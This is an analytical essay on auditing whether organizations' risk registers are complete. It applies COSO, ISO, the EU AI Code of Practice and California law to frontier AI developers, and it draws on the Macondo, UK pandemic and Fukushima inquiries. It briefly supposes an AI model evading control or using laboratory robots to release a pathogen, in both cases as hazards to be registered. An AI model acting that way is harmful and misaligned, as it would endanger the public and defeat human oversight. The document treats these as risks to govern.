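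COSO published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* in February 2026. Its 2021 paper on AI had used the enterprise risk framework (TSCPA, *Considering Recent COSO Guidance*), but the new guidance applies the 2013 internal control framework, which usually deals with operations, reporting and compliance. The guidance approaches risk through generative AI's capabilities, such as extracting data, reconciling transactions, carrying out tasks autonomously and monitoring controls (Deloitte, *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*). It also includes risk assessment tools and covers the whole AI lifecycle (Lamb, *COSO Issues GenAI Guidance*, 2026). COSO issued two companion documents, on corporate governance and enterprise risk management (RSM, *COSO issues guidance on GenAI, governance and decision confidence*, 2026).

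A company could use the list of capabilities to look for hazards in each AI tool it has adopted, which is better than waiting for incidents. But many of these capabilities are ones used by finance departments and other business users. A frontier developer could apply the guidance correctly to its own accounts and still not learn whether a customer could use its model to start an epidemic.

ISO 31000, the international standard that gives general guidelines on risk management, recommends that organizations identify risks whether or not they control the sources, and that they consider the limits of their knowledge. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts this advice to AI and adds an annex of common risk sources, including the level of automation. Both standards give an auditor reasonable criteria, but neither includes an instruction to search for missing risks.

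### The EU's identification process

The EU's rules are much more specific. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI that deals with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators presume a company that follows the Code complies with the AI Act.

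Measure 2.1 of the chapter sets out how a signatory identifies systemic risks:

1. It compiles a list of risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It has to consider research and other general information, what it knows about this model and similar ones, serious incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the EU's AI Office and bodies that the office endorses.
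2. It analyses the nature and the sources of each risk on the list.
3. It decides which of them are systemic.
4. It adds four specified risks, whatever the analysis found: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

An auditor can check the fourth step in minutes. A signatory whose list omits harmful manipulation has failed it, even if the signatory believes its model can't manipulate anyone. Meta, whose published framework did not cover manipulation, had said by July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, according to CSET.

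The second step is more useful for unusual hazards. An appendix lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk, made up of 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 features of a model's design or setting. The capabilities include controlling physical systems, and the features include access to them. A developer that worked through the appendix would have had to think about the laboratory robots. If its records don't mention them, the auditor can cite the appendix. The lists are explicitly non-exhaustive, so a developer can't defend an omission by saying the source wasn't listed.

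A company can legitimately exclude risks at the third step. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The release of a dangerous pathogen would probably qualify. The risk of a robot breaking a technician's arm would not, though it should still be on the company's own register.

Likelihood is not one of these three characteristics, so rarity alone is a weak reason for dropping a risk. A developer could argue otherwise, because another recital refers readers to the AI Act's definition of risk when they are in doubt about the appendix, and that definition combines probability with severity. The precautionary recital supports the opposite conclusion, because it stresses precaution where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment and calls on signatories to extrapolate from trends in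 research and adoption when they identify risks. Recitals guide the reading of the commitments and are not commitments themselves, but a developer that left out a risk only because it had no data would have trouble reconciling that with the text.

In its report to the AI Office, the company must describe how it identified systemic risks and which ones it identified. The chapter requires signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and provide them on request, but it doesn't expressly require a list of rejected candidates. An auditor should therefore ask for the list from the first step, compare it with the final one, and check that there is a dated reason for every risk that was dropped.

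The chapter is less demanding about the search itself. It lists eight methods for gathering general information, including literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert panels and interviews with the public, but leaves the choice to the company. It also describes most of this work as research into risks that the company has already identified. Under Measure 2.1, the same information is also used to identify risks, and the chapter says some steps may need repeating. Even so, a company could settle its list of risks before doing the research, though the dates on its search records would show this.

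Signatories must also include open-ended testing in their model evaluations, to find unexpected behaviours and emergent properties. This requirement comes closest to a search for hazards that nobody has named. But the tests are still part of analysing a particular risk, and a team testing for cyberattacks will probably notice surprises in software more readily than in a laboratory.

CSET considers the Code more rigorous than the industry's existing practice, but criticizes how little the public will see. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so outsiders may be unable to repeat the comparison between the first list and the final one.

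### Assurance under the Code

Commitment 8 requires signatories to make someone responsible for assurance about the adequacy of their "systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes". The glossary defines systemic risk assessment to include identification, so the assurance has to cover how the company found its risks as well as how it scored them. Because the assurance is about adequacy, a chief audit executive would also need to do more than confirm that the process exists or that risk workshops took place.

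But the duty concerns the process, and the chapter doesn't require the assurance provider to search for risks a second time. Gomez and colleagues note that the Code puts no direct obligations on an outside provider and lets the company decide how to organize the work. The Code also doesn't specify a level of assurance.

Measure 1.3 also requires the company to assess its safety framework at least every 12 months after it puts a model on the market. The company has to judge whether its processes suit the risks from its models, both as it develops and uses them now and as it expects to over the next 12 months. A plan to connect the model to laboratory robots in the autumn should affect this spring's assessment. Each update to the framework also needs a changelog with a version number, a date and the reasons for the change. An auditor can use the changelogs to find a risk category that the company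 removed, but not one that it never included.

What counts as adequate depends partly on what other developers do. The glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of such models accept as best, so developers can all meet that benchmark while overlooking the same hazard. The framework must match the "state of the art", which goes beyond best practice to include the forefront of research. An auditor challenging an industry-wide oversight should therefore base the argument on research.

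The chapter's chairs, who led the drafting, called for regular reviews, for example every two years, and for continuing guidance from the AI Office. According to the text, readers should interpret it together with any such guidance. An auditor who cites Measure 2.1 should give the version and date, and check what the AI Office has issued since.

### American laws and a comparison

American legislation has weaker requirements for identifying risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require an independent audit. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with CBRN weapons, carries out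 a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. This definition doesn't clearly cover an accidental release from the robot laboratory. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test models for listed dangers such as loss of control.

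The table compares the main instruments against the four senses of "complete". "Partly" means an auditor could build a criterion from the text but would have to add something.

| Instrument | Everything that exists | Reasonably foreseeable | Reference list | Adequate search | Must an auditor look for missing risks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The IIA's standards | No | No | Partly: broad risk areas | Partly: the auditor's own risk assessment | Yes within an audit; only recommended for the whole organization |
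| COSO's 2017 framework | No | No | No | Partly: no standard of thoroughness | No |
| COSO's 2026 guidance | No | No | Partly: AI capabilities | Partly: assessment tools | No |
| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | No | No | Partly: AI risk sources | Partly: general advice | No |
| European Commission's chapter | No | Partly: expected uses and trends | Yes for four risks, partly for others | Mostly: steps and inputs, free choice of methods | No, but someone must give assurance that the process is adequate |
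| California's Act | No | Yes, within the listed kinds | Yes: the listed kinds | No | No |

None of the instruments requires a register of every risk that exists. For an AI developer, the best approach is probably to use the Code's process as the audit criterion and follow the IIA's rules in conducting the audit. The Code sets out what the developer should have considered, and the IIA requires auditors to compile their own list of risks.

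### How auditors word an opinion

Under the IIA's definition, assurance always involves a comparison with "established criteria", so an opinion needs an object, a period and criteria. The opinion "the register is complete" has an object but no period or criteria.

Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not certainty, and accountants express it as a positive opinion. An opinion on a developer's risk register could read: "In our opinion, from January to June the company's process for identifying catastrophic risks met the criteria in Annex A in all material respects."

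Limited assurance takes less work, perhaps interviews and reading the main documents. Accountants state the conclusion in the negative: "Based on the procedures in Annex B, nothing came to our attention to suggest that the process failed to meet the criteria." A board member could easily take this to mean that nothing is missing from the register. The list of procedures has to accompany the statement because an auditor who had done almost nothing could truthfully write the same sentence.

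Outside auditors also have set ways to report problems. They give a qualified opinion when the criteria were met "except for" a stated problem, such as one missing group of hazards, and an adverse opinion when the process as a whole failed. If the company withholds the search records, the auditor may have to issue a disclaimer, which means giving no opinion. Internal auditors more often use a rating scale, and the IIA's example runs from "satisfactory" to "unsatisfactory". If their access is restricted, internal auditors must raise this with management, and with the board if management doesn't resolve it.

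Sampling shows what even reasonable assurance can mean here. Suppose the auditor traces 30 randomly drawn hazard records to the register and finds an entry for every one. If a tenth of all such records had no matching entry, a clean sample like this would occur only about 4% of the time:

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

The auditor can be fairly confident that the register covers at least 90% of the recorded hazards. Raising that figure to 99% takes a clean sample of about 300. Neither sample can reveal hazards that the company never recorded, and a random draw could easily miss the one record about a pathogen among thousands about minor faults. The auditor should also deliberately select the most severe records, and report those results separately because they can't be projected to the rest.

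### Proving that risk identification was inadequate

The IIA defines a finding as a gap between the criteria and the condition, which is what the auditor observed. If there is no gap, the auditors must give assurance that the process is effective. This makes weak criteria dangerous. If the criterion is "management holds a risk workshop every quarter", a company with minutes of four workshops will get a favourable conclusion, whether or not anyone discussed AI risks at them.

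Auditors have some protection against this because they must judge whether the criteria set by the board and senior management are adequate. If they aren't, auditors must identify better ones in discussion with the board or senior management, who may prefer criteria that are easier to pass. It helps to settle the criteria before anyone knows what the audit will find.

A finding on the laboratory robots could look like this:

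| Element | What the auditor writes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The company follows Measure 2.1, and its own procedure requires a risk review of every new tool | The Code, with its version and date; the company's procedure |
| Condition | The model has controlled the robots since March, and the June register has no entry for a release | Access logs; a saved copy of the register; search records |
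| Root cause | The product team doesn't tell the risk team about new tools | Interviews with both teams; approval forms |
| Effect | Nobody has tested for the hazard, chosen controls for it or taken responsibility for it | Test plans; the list of risk owners |
| Significance | Potentially catastrophic harm; likelihood unknown | A biologist's written assessment |

The last row is the hardest because the IIA has auditors consider both likelihood and impact when they judge significance, and nobody has a frequency for an accident that has never happened. A manager could say that the risk is too speculative to matter, but the auditor can reply that the procedure did fail. Every new tool goes through the same approval process, so the company has probably missed other hazards, and the auditor can test this by tracing ten more tools to the register.

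The evidence has to be relevant, reliable and sufficient. It is more reliable if the auditor obtains it directly or confirms it from another source, so an access log that the auditor extracted is better than a manager's recollection. It is sufficient if another competent person could repeat the work and reach the same conclusion. For a missing hazard, the auditor therefore has to record which sources they searched, which version of the register they used and why no existing entry covers the hazard. Without that explanation, management can say that the entry on customers and pathogens was meant to include the robots.

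If the company kept no records of its search for risks, the auditor may be unable to show which risks the company considered. Under the IIA's standards, auditors who can't obtain relevant evidence must decide whether to report its absence as a finding. They should nearly always report it if the company has committed to a structured process.

If management still disagrees, the auditors don't have to change their result without a valid reason, and both sides can put their positions in writing. If the chief audit executive concludes that management has accepted more risk than the organization's limits allow, and senior management doesn't resolve the matter, it must go to the board, which then decides whether the robots keep running.

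## Organizations whose risk registers missed their own disasters

After a disaster, investigators can often check what the organization had recorded about the event in its risk register. Their reports are probably the best evidence on how registers fail. In several well-known disasters, the organization had an entry that seemed to cover the event, but the entry was too narrow or vague, or nobody acted on it.

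### Three kinds of failure

Suppose the AI developer's laboratory robots do release a dangerous pathogen. An investigator who opens the company's register could find any of the following.

| Failure | What the register contains | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No entry for a release | A better search for hazards |
| Misdescribed | "Laboratory incident", scored 4 out of 25 because of lost working days | A better description or score |
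| Not acted on | "Release of a pathogen", scored 20, with a containment review eight months overdue | An owner with the authority to stop the work |

A company that adds entries to its risk register after a disaster fixes only the problem of missing entries. If the risk was already listed but the containment review was overdue, a longer register would only increase the number of entries that staff ignore.

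Whether a hazard was absent from the register or misdescribed in it depends on how generously the investigator reads the entries. Here too, it helps to apply the rule that two hazards may share an entry only if the same evidence, controls and owner serve for both. Sorting the findings of official inquiries also takes some judgement, because one disaster can involve several failures and the inquiries don't use these categories.

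### The Macondo well

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP leased from the contractor Transocean. Eleven men died, and almost five million barrels of oil flowed into the sea over 87 days. The crew had been closing the well temporarily so that the rig could leave, but the cement at the bottom failed to hold back the oil and gas.

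President Obama set up the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to find the causes of the spill. Its *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) found that the well team's risk register dealt only with effects on time and cost and "did not include safety as an element".

The offshore regulator BOEMRE's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) describes the form differently. It says the spreadsheet offered eight categories, including health and safety, the environment and reputation. BP's staff entered 23 risks and put them all under cost, production or schedule. They filed a well control problem under cost.

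In both accounts, the team recorded no safety risks. But the difference between the accounts would matter to an auditor, because anyone who checked only the template would have found a safety category and missed that none of the 23 entries was a safety risk.

One of those entries described an event much like the disaster. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reports that the team rated the impact of an uncontrolled well event as "medium", or $1 million to $3 million. The team considered only cost and relied on its members' experience of comparable events. BP was paying about $533,000 a day for the rig, so the rated impact equaled about two to six days' rent.

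The team had rated the loss of the drilled hole, presumably through stuck pipe or drilling fluid leaking into the rock. Both problems did occur earlier at Macondo, so the entry was reasonable for that scenario. It did not cover a blowout, which is an uncontrolled flow of oil or gas out of a well, though someone who read only the heading would have thought it did.

Macondo is best classed as a misdescribed hazard, though it is a close call because a lost hole and a fatal explosion need different controls. On a strict reading, the blowout was missing from the risk register.

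BP had reason to know about the problem. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005, it designed a management system that required an annually updated register with specific measures to reduce safety and environmental risks, but its Gulf of Mexico drilling unit was still using an older method that focused on drilling efficiency. An internal review in 2008 noted a "need for stronger major hazard awareness" in the Gulf.

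According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the unit's draft risk management plan from the same month that the Macondo team completed its register contained a more direct warning that in many cases "major hazard and accident risks are not included in register". Nobody revised the Macondo register in response. The unit was due to adopt the company's newer risk standard in June 2010, two months after the blowout.

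The team had also stopped using the register. BOEMRE found no risk analysis in it after 20 June 2009, ten months before the disaster, and the National Commission found no sign that anyone used it once drilling began. BP required outside experts to review a well plan before drilling but had no comparable review during drilling. The team made almost every decision that the commission's lawyers linked to the blowout during that later period. It changed its procedure for closing the well several times in the nine days before the blowout without formally analyzing the risks. The register didn't include the hazards those changes created because the team had already stopped using it.

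BP's staff could keep detailed records when they wanted to. They tracked about 10,000 cost items for the well, down to a $15 cargo box. The commission's lawyers identified nine decisions that increased the risk, seven of which saved time.

Transocean had also received a warning. On 23 December 2009, the crew of one of its North Sea rigs was replacing heavy drilling fluid with seawater, as the Deepwater Horizon's crew would do four months later. The North Sea crew had tested the only barrier holding back the oil and gas and judged it sound, but it then failed. They closed the well in time.

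Transocean's staff prepared a presentation on this near miss, warning that tested barriers can fail, but they gave it only to supervisors in the North Sea. The company then posted an advisory to an electronic document platform on 5 April 2010. The National Commission found no sign that anyone connected with the Deepwater Horizon saw it. Transocean had identified the hazard and written down what crews should do, but failed to act on this knowledge.

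Another such failure involved the blowout preventer, the stack of seabed valves meant to seal the well in an emergency. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 2* (2014) records that the rig's hazard analysis had identified failures of the preventer's components, but the preventer was not classed as a safety-critical element. Equipment in that class normally gets stricter checks because its failure could lead to a major accident.

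The crew probably couldn't have filled the gaps in the register if BP had asked them to. On 8 March they had taken about half an hour to notice a kick, an inflow of oil and gas. BP's wells team leader then asked Transocean's rig manager how the crew could improve its awareness of hazards. The manager asked the crew for ideas and reported that none of them could think of anything they weren't already doing. He suggested bringing in somebody from outside the industry. The car mechanics in the fault-tree experiments had much the same difficulty.

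### The UK's pandemic planning

From 2005 until just before Covid-19, the UK government's risk assessments described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency facing the country. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, quotes the briefing that officials gave to a new health secretary. The officials estimated a 3% chance of an influenza pandemic in any year, because there had been three pandemics in the 20th century, and put deaths in a "reasonable worst case scenario" at 750,000.

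These figures did not hide the danger. If the chance is 3% every year, the chance of at least one pandemic within a decade is about one in four:

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

Hallett concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", influenza. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, covered only influenza, and paid too little attention to prevention or to the social and economic effects of the response. Officials virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived.

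Spare hospital capacity would help in any pandemic, so an influenza entry had some use. But planners had neglected other controls, in particular a quickly expandable system for testing, contact tracing and isolation. An auditor could have asked in 2018, without predicting a coronavirus, which of the listed controls would still work against a virus other than influenza.

The register therefore misdescribed the hazard. The hazard's high score may have made the narrow description harder to notice. In 2019, many people in the UK and abroad believed the country was among the best prepared in the world.

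Hallett also explains why the description stayed narrow for so long. Officials learned too little from emergency exercises and earlier outbreaks. Ministers did not see a broad enough range of scientific opinion and did too little to challenge the advice they received. Advisers had too little freedom to dissent, and groupthink often weakened their advice.

The other governments in the UK did little to check the UK's risk assessment independently. Scotland published one assessment of its own, in 2018, which officials produced by replacing the population figures in the UK document with Scottish ones. Northern Ireland's assessments of 2009 and 2013 applied the UK's approach and added little on infectious disease. An auditor who treated these documents as separate searches for risks would have counted the UK's search several times.

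The UK government says it has since strengthened the national risk assessment by having more outsiders challenge it. Whether this broadens the entries will depend on who the outsiders are and whether they draw up their own lists before seeing the official one.

### Wales and Northern Ireland

The Welsh Government and Northern Ireland's health department also kept corporate registers, which list risks to an organization's own work. These are closer to a company's register than a national risk assessment is, and they failed in different ways.

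The Welsh Government's 2014 corporate register mentioned pandemic influenza as one of five examples of the hazards facing Wales, but only in broad terms, with little information about preparedness. The 2019 edition did not mention pandemic influenza. According to Hallett, its authors tried to cover every type of civil emergency with the term "disruption event".

An entry that covers floods, cyberattacks and pandemics alike is too broad to be much use. Pandemic influenza was still on the register of the government's health and social services group, but officials do not appear to have treated it as an important issue for the whole government. A hazard can be on one register and practically absent from the one that senior leaders use.

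The scores in the corporate register indicated that the Welsh Government thought it had become better at reducing the impact of a pandemic. Andrew Goodall, its most senior official from 2021, told the inquiry that the risks had been too generalized, which "probably gave some inappropriate assurance". He said that in hindsight the scores should have been higher. The register misdescribed the risk, and did so in such vague terms that the entry was almost absent.

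Part of the problem was that the register was designed to cover only risks to the Welsh Government's ability to carry out its responsibilities. Wales had no national register of risks to its people, and the Welsh Government had still not introduced one by June 2024, although a review had recommended it the year before.

Northern Ireland's health department had a much better register. In its 2018–19 register, the department warned that health and social care services might be unable to respond to an emergency because of "inadequate planning and preparedness". This warning about a control was accurate and did not depend on the type of virus, but Hallett found that insufficient action followed.

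This is the clearest case of a hazard that people recorded but did not act on. An auditor looking only for missing hazards would have passed the register and overlooked the problem, which was how little the department had changed since making the entry. The same applies to an AI developer whose register lists the risk that its monitoring team could not handle a serious attack. The entry is worth having, but if the team's staffing and tools are the same a year later, the company has not addressed the risk.

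### The tsunami estimates at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami about 14 to 15 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), said that nobody could have predicted the size of the wave. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, NAIIC, to investigate. Its chairman called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen and prevented. The commission also found a "distortion of risk management at TEPCO" (International House of Japan, 2026).

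After the accident, The Yomiuri Shimbun's *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011) cited unnamed government sources who said that TEPCO had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the plant. A separate government inquiry had discovered the calculation, which TEPCO had not used in its defences.

TEPCO disputed the calculation's value. A spokesman quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions* called it a voluntary trial that assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". The analysts had based the calculation on an 1896 tsunami. They had no wave model for the part of the ocean trench off Fukushima because no tsunami had started there before.

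An auditor who raises an unprecedented hazard at an AI company will probably hear much the same argument. It has some force, because engineers can produce alarming results by feeding severe assumptions into a model, and no company can build defences against every one. But without building a higher sea wall, TEPCO could still have put the estimate on a register with a low confidence rating, paid for a better wave model and asked what a wave of that height would do to the plant's backup power.

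Greenpeace International's *Lessons from Fukushima* reports that the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organisation had already considered a 15-metre tsunami hitting a plant behind a 13-metre breakwater, with reactors about the size of two of those at Fukushima, and predicted the loss of all power sources. It also reports that a TEPCO team in 2007 put the chance of a tsunami of at least 6 metres at 10% over 50 years. That is about 0.2% a year, which may sound negligible to a manager who thinks one year ahead. Greenpeace opposes nuclear power, so its account of both studies needs checking against the originals.

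If these accounts are right, TEPCO knew about the hazard and failed to act. But the estimates come from hazard studies, not a risk register, so they don't show whether the company had a register entry for a large tsunami or how it scored one. Fukushima is therefore weaker evidence about registers than the British and American cases. It does support starting an audit outside the register, because an auditor who found the 2008 calculation could have checked whether the register had a matching entry.

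### Sorting the cases

The table lists the main failure in each case and a check that could have revealed it before the disaster.

| Case | Main failure | A check that was possible beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| BP, Macondo | Misdescribed; hazards from later changes were absent | Read the scenario behind each heading; compare the date of the last analysis with the start of drilling |
| UK government | Misdescribed | Ask which controls depend on the virus being influenza |
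| Welsh Government | Misdescribed, close to absent | Ask for the events, controls and owners under "disruption event" |
| Northern Ireland's health department | Not acted on | Ask what had changed since the warning |
| TEPCO, Fukushima | Probably not acted on | Trace the 2008 estimate to an entry and a decision |

In each case, somebody had written about the hazard, or a similar one, before the disaster. The cases therefore give little guidance on finding dangers that nobody has imagined. They suggest that an auditor can learn a great deal by reading the register's entries closely and comparing them with the organization's other documents.

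However, inquiries may make failures to act on warnings look more common than they are, compared with failures to foresee a hazard. Investigators can find a written warning and show that no one acted on it. If no one ever thought of the hazard, they have much less to find and may describe the accident as bad luck.

### Studies of many failures

The best-known study of patterns across many corporate crises is *Roads to Ruin* (2011), which Cass Business School produced for Airmic, a British association for risk managers. Punter (2011), in *The road to ruin*, says seven of the firms studied collapsed and the state had to rescue three, while most of the rest suffered large losses.

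FM Magazine's *Understanding the causes of corporate failure* reports that the study's 18 detailed cases involve 23 companies, which had total assets of more than $6 trillion before their crises. The companies include the insurer AIG, the bank Northern Rock, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, the railway company Railtrack and BP.

The researchers concluded that these crises had common causes even though the industries differed. They identified seven general types of underlying risk that boards had failed to see or chosen to ignore, according to Insurance Post's *Airmic 2011* (2011). They wrote that boards, particularly chairmen and non-executive directors, had a "large, important blind spot" for such risks. They proposed helping risk managers bring weaknesses to the directors' attention.

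This fits the Welsh case, in which the senior leaders' register was vaguer than the health group's. It also suits one of the study's sponsors, Airmic, which represents risk managers, because the study recommends that boards listen to risk managers more. The recommendation could still be correct, but it would be more convincing with evidence that companies whose boards listened had fewer disasters.

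*Roads to Ruin* can't provide that evidence, because the researchers chose the companies for having had a crisis. It is also more about boards and organizations than registers, and it doesn't count how often the relevant hazard was absent, misdescribed, or listed but ignored.

### Companies that had no disaster

Evidence drawn only from failures can make an ordinary weakness look like a cause. Suppose investigators study 20 disasters and find that in 16 of them the register omitted or misdescribed the hazard. To interpret that finding, they also need to know how often registers had the same flaw at companies that had no disaster. The table shows two possible worlds, each with 1,000 companies and the same 20 disasters.

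| | Companies with a gap | Disasters among them | Companies without a gap | Disasters among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps are common | 800 | 16 (2%) | 200 | 4 (2%) |
| Gaps are less common | 400 | 16 (4%) | 600 | 4 (0.7%) |

In the first world, a gap in the register makes no difference to the chance of a disaster, while in the second, companies with a gap are six times as likely to have a disaster. The 20 inquiries would be identical in both worlds, so someone who reads only the inquiries can't tell which world they are in.

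Some evidence from Macondo suggests that such gaps were common. According to BP's draft plan, major hazards were missing "in many cases", not just at one well, yet BP's other wells in the Gulf did not blow out that April. The North Sea crew made the same mistake about a tested barrier but avoided a blowout because they closed the well in time. An incomplete register was therefore not enough to cause a disaster on its own. It may still have contributed, since a team that never lists a blowout as a risk is less likely to question a risky change to its plans.

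Studying only disasters can also hide the benefits of registers. If an engineer reads an entry, replaces a faulty valve and nothing happens, there is no inquiry or report, so an unknown number of averted disasters may be missing from the record. Companies that leave out a hazard and are lucky are missing too, because nobody investigates them. These two groups would support opposite conclusions about how well registers work.

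Another problem is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how events turned out to think the outcome was easier to predict than it was. The National Commission's lawyers wrote that better management "would almost certainly have prevented the blowout", and the chairman of NAIIC was just as confident about Fukushima. Both may be right, but they made these judgements after seeing which of many possible accidents had happened.

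A UK planner in 2015 had reason to choose influenza, which was well understood and had caused pandemics before. If a severe influenza pandemic had struck in 2020, an inquiry might have praised the same ranking. The criticism that depends least on hindsight is that the government prepared for only one type of pandemic, since an auditor could have pointed this out without knowing which virus would come next.

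Documents written before the event, such as BP's draft plan and the Northern Irish warning, give some protection against hindsight because they could not have been invented afterwards. But investigators still choose which documents to quote, and a large organization probably has a memo warning of almost anything. The UK inquiry's team judged more than 18,000 documents relevant to its first report alone.

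The fair test is to collect all the equally serious warnings from the same period and count how many proved correct. If TEPCO's engineers had produced 50 estimates as alarming as the one in 2008, ignoring the 2008 estimate would be easier to excuse than if they had produced two. Investigators of a single disaster have little reason to make this count, but an internal auditor could do it at any time by checking what happened to each of last year's most serious warnings.

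Neither *Roads to Ruin* nor any of these inquiries has a proper comparison group, which would consist of organizations that did similar work with similar exposure to the hazard, whether or not they later had an accident. Researchers would save copies of the registers on a fixed date. Reviewers who did not know the outcomes would then check every register against the same list of hazards and record whether each hazard was absent, misdescribed or without follow-up. Researchers would compare the results with the accident records only after this review was complete.

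Such a study would be hard to do because disasters are rare. If one company in 1,000 has a disaster each year, researchers who followed 500 companies for ten years could expect about five. They would also need access to the registers of companies that have had no disaster and no reason to publish them.

Less serious events would give researchers more data. In oil drilling, they could compare the registers of wells that had kicks with those of wells that didn't. BOEMRE noted that US operators had to report losses of well control but not kicks, and recommended collecting kick reports so the regulator could look for trends. However, a good record on kicks doesn't prove that a company would avoid a blowout, because avoiding small failures and surviving a large one may take different controls.

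Researchers could also use Covid-19 to compare countries without selecting them by outcome, because the virus reached nearly every country within months, regardless of what its government had on its register. They could check whether governments with a broader pandemic entry had suitable controls ready sooner. The results would be hard to interpret because countries also differ in geography, politics, and the age and health of their populations. Comparing the four parts of the UK would help little because they had all followed the same method.

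In 2025, METR counted only about a dozen AI companies that had published a frontier safety framework, far too few to compare disaster rates. Researchers would have to compare products or teams within those companies, using near misses instead of disasters, and would need the companies' permission to see the registers.

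## Why registers favour risks that are easy to measure and defend

A manager who writes a frank register entry informs the board, but also creates a document that a plaintiff's lawyer or a regulator may read years later. Suppose a biologist at the AI developer with the laboratory robots proposes an entry about a released pathogen. The entry could change as it passes through the company:

| Draft | Wording | Last editor |
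|---|---|---|
| First | "Our model could use the robots to make and release a pathogen. We have no test for this and can't estimate the likelihood." | Biologist |
| Second | "Potential biosafety incident involving automated laboratory equipment. Likelihood: low." | Company lawyer |
| Third | Merged into "Third-party integration risk" | Risk team |

Each editor had a respectable reason. The lawyer removed an admission that could hurt the company in court, and the risk team wanted fewer entries that it couldn't plot on a chart. But no evidence supports the word "low", and a director who reads the third draft won't learn about the pathogen.

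### Primary and secondary risk

Secondary risk management means managing the risk that an organization or its staff will be blamed or held liable, instead of the primary risk of harm. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, introduced the idea in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004).

His first example is financial auditing. The primary risk is that a company's financial statements contain a serious error, and the secondary risk is that the auditors lose money or reputation over it. Auditors can reduce the secondary risk by turning away difficult clients or filling their reports with disclaimers, but neither makes any company's accounts more accurate.

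Power saw the same habit elsewhere. University staff wrote blander references for their students, and employers began to hire consultants to find the information that references no longer contained. The press expected accountants and lawyers to send the authorities a wave of "defensive" reports about possible money laundering. Power thought it was rational for each of these people to avoid blame, and he didn't accuse them of bad faith. He thought the damage came from whole professions avoiding blame at once.

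A company that depends on its brand could object that the distinction is artificial, because losing its reputation would be its greatest loss. Power accepts that such a company has good reason to protect its name. The objection is weaker for the catastrophic risks in an AI developer's register, since most of the people who would die in an epidemic are neither its shareholders nor its staff. Power also points out that a small event, such as a minor fine, can badly damage a reputation. A register that ranks risks by reputational damage could therefore put a chatbot's offensive joke above a hazard that has never been in the news.

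After the banking crisis, Power argued in *The risk management of nothing* (2009) that enterprise risk management had followed a "logic of the audit trail", concentrating on paperwork that showed who did what and when. In Power's view, it treated risks separately when it should have dealt with the connections between them. Power concluded that the security it provided was limited at best and illusory at worst.

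Both works are essays. Power himself called the review of old accounting magazines that opens the 2004 lecture "impressionistic". Better evidence comes from researchers who have watched or interviewed risk managers.

### From blame to a missing entry

Applied to a register, the argument runs as follows:

1. Managers answer for what the register records.
2. An entry that nobody can quantify exposes its manager to blame without offering a credible control to point to.
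3. Managers reduce this exposure when they can.
4. So they soften, merge or drop the entries that nobody can quantify.

Some of the evidence for the first premise comes from *Risk Management in large Danish public capital investment programmes* (Themsen, 2014), which studied a railway signalling programme and the construction of 16 hospitals. The signalling project's managers wanted the risk figures mainly to help them think, and didn't much care whether the figures rose. The finance ministry and the national audit office did care, because they took a rise as a sign that the programme had become less certain to meet its objectives. Overseers like these can hold a candid entry against managers long before anything goes wrong.

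Other organizations barely hold managers to account for their registers. Kutsch and colleagues examined 21 information systems projects in ten organizations, working backwards from risks that had led to significant events. In 16 of the projects, the manager abandoned the prescribed process before carrying out any responses. In most of them, the majority of recorded risks had no owner and no treatment. If nobody follows up an entry, the manager has little to lose by recording a frightening risk, and the first premise fails. The register could then be candid but useless, because nobody acts on the risks it lists.

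For *Deliberate ignorance in project risk management*, Kutsch and Hall (2010) interviewed 18 people who ran IT projects, with budgets from £8,000 to £1 billion, about risks they knew of and ignored. One interviewee's team had looked for "easily identifiable" risks, although these did not really threaten the project. The same interviewee found human problems hard to put into words, whereas the answer to a missing lorry was to send another.

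Others kept quiet for commercial reasons rather than fear of blame. One didn't want to be the "doomsayer" when everybody was excited about a new project, and another feared losing the work to a competitor if the client heard about the risks. Some saw risks that had not yet happened as a kind of fiction and preferred to spend their time on facts. Kutsch and Hall deliberately chose people who had faced extreme difficulties, so the interviews show how known risks disappear but not how often this happens.

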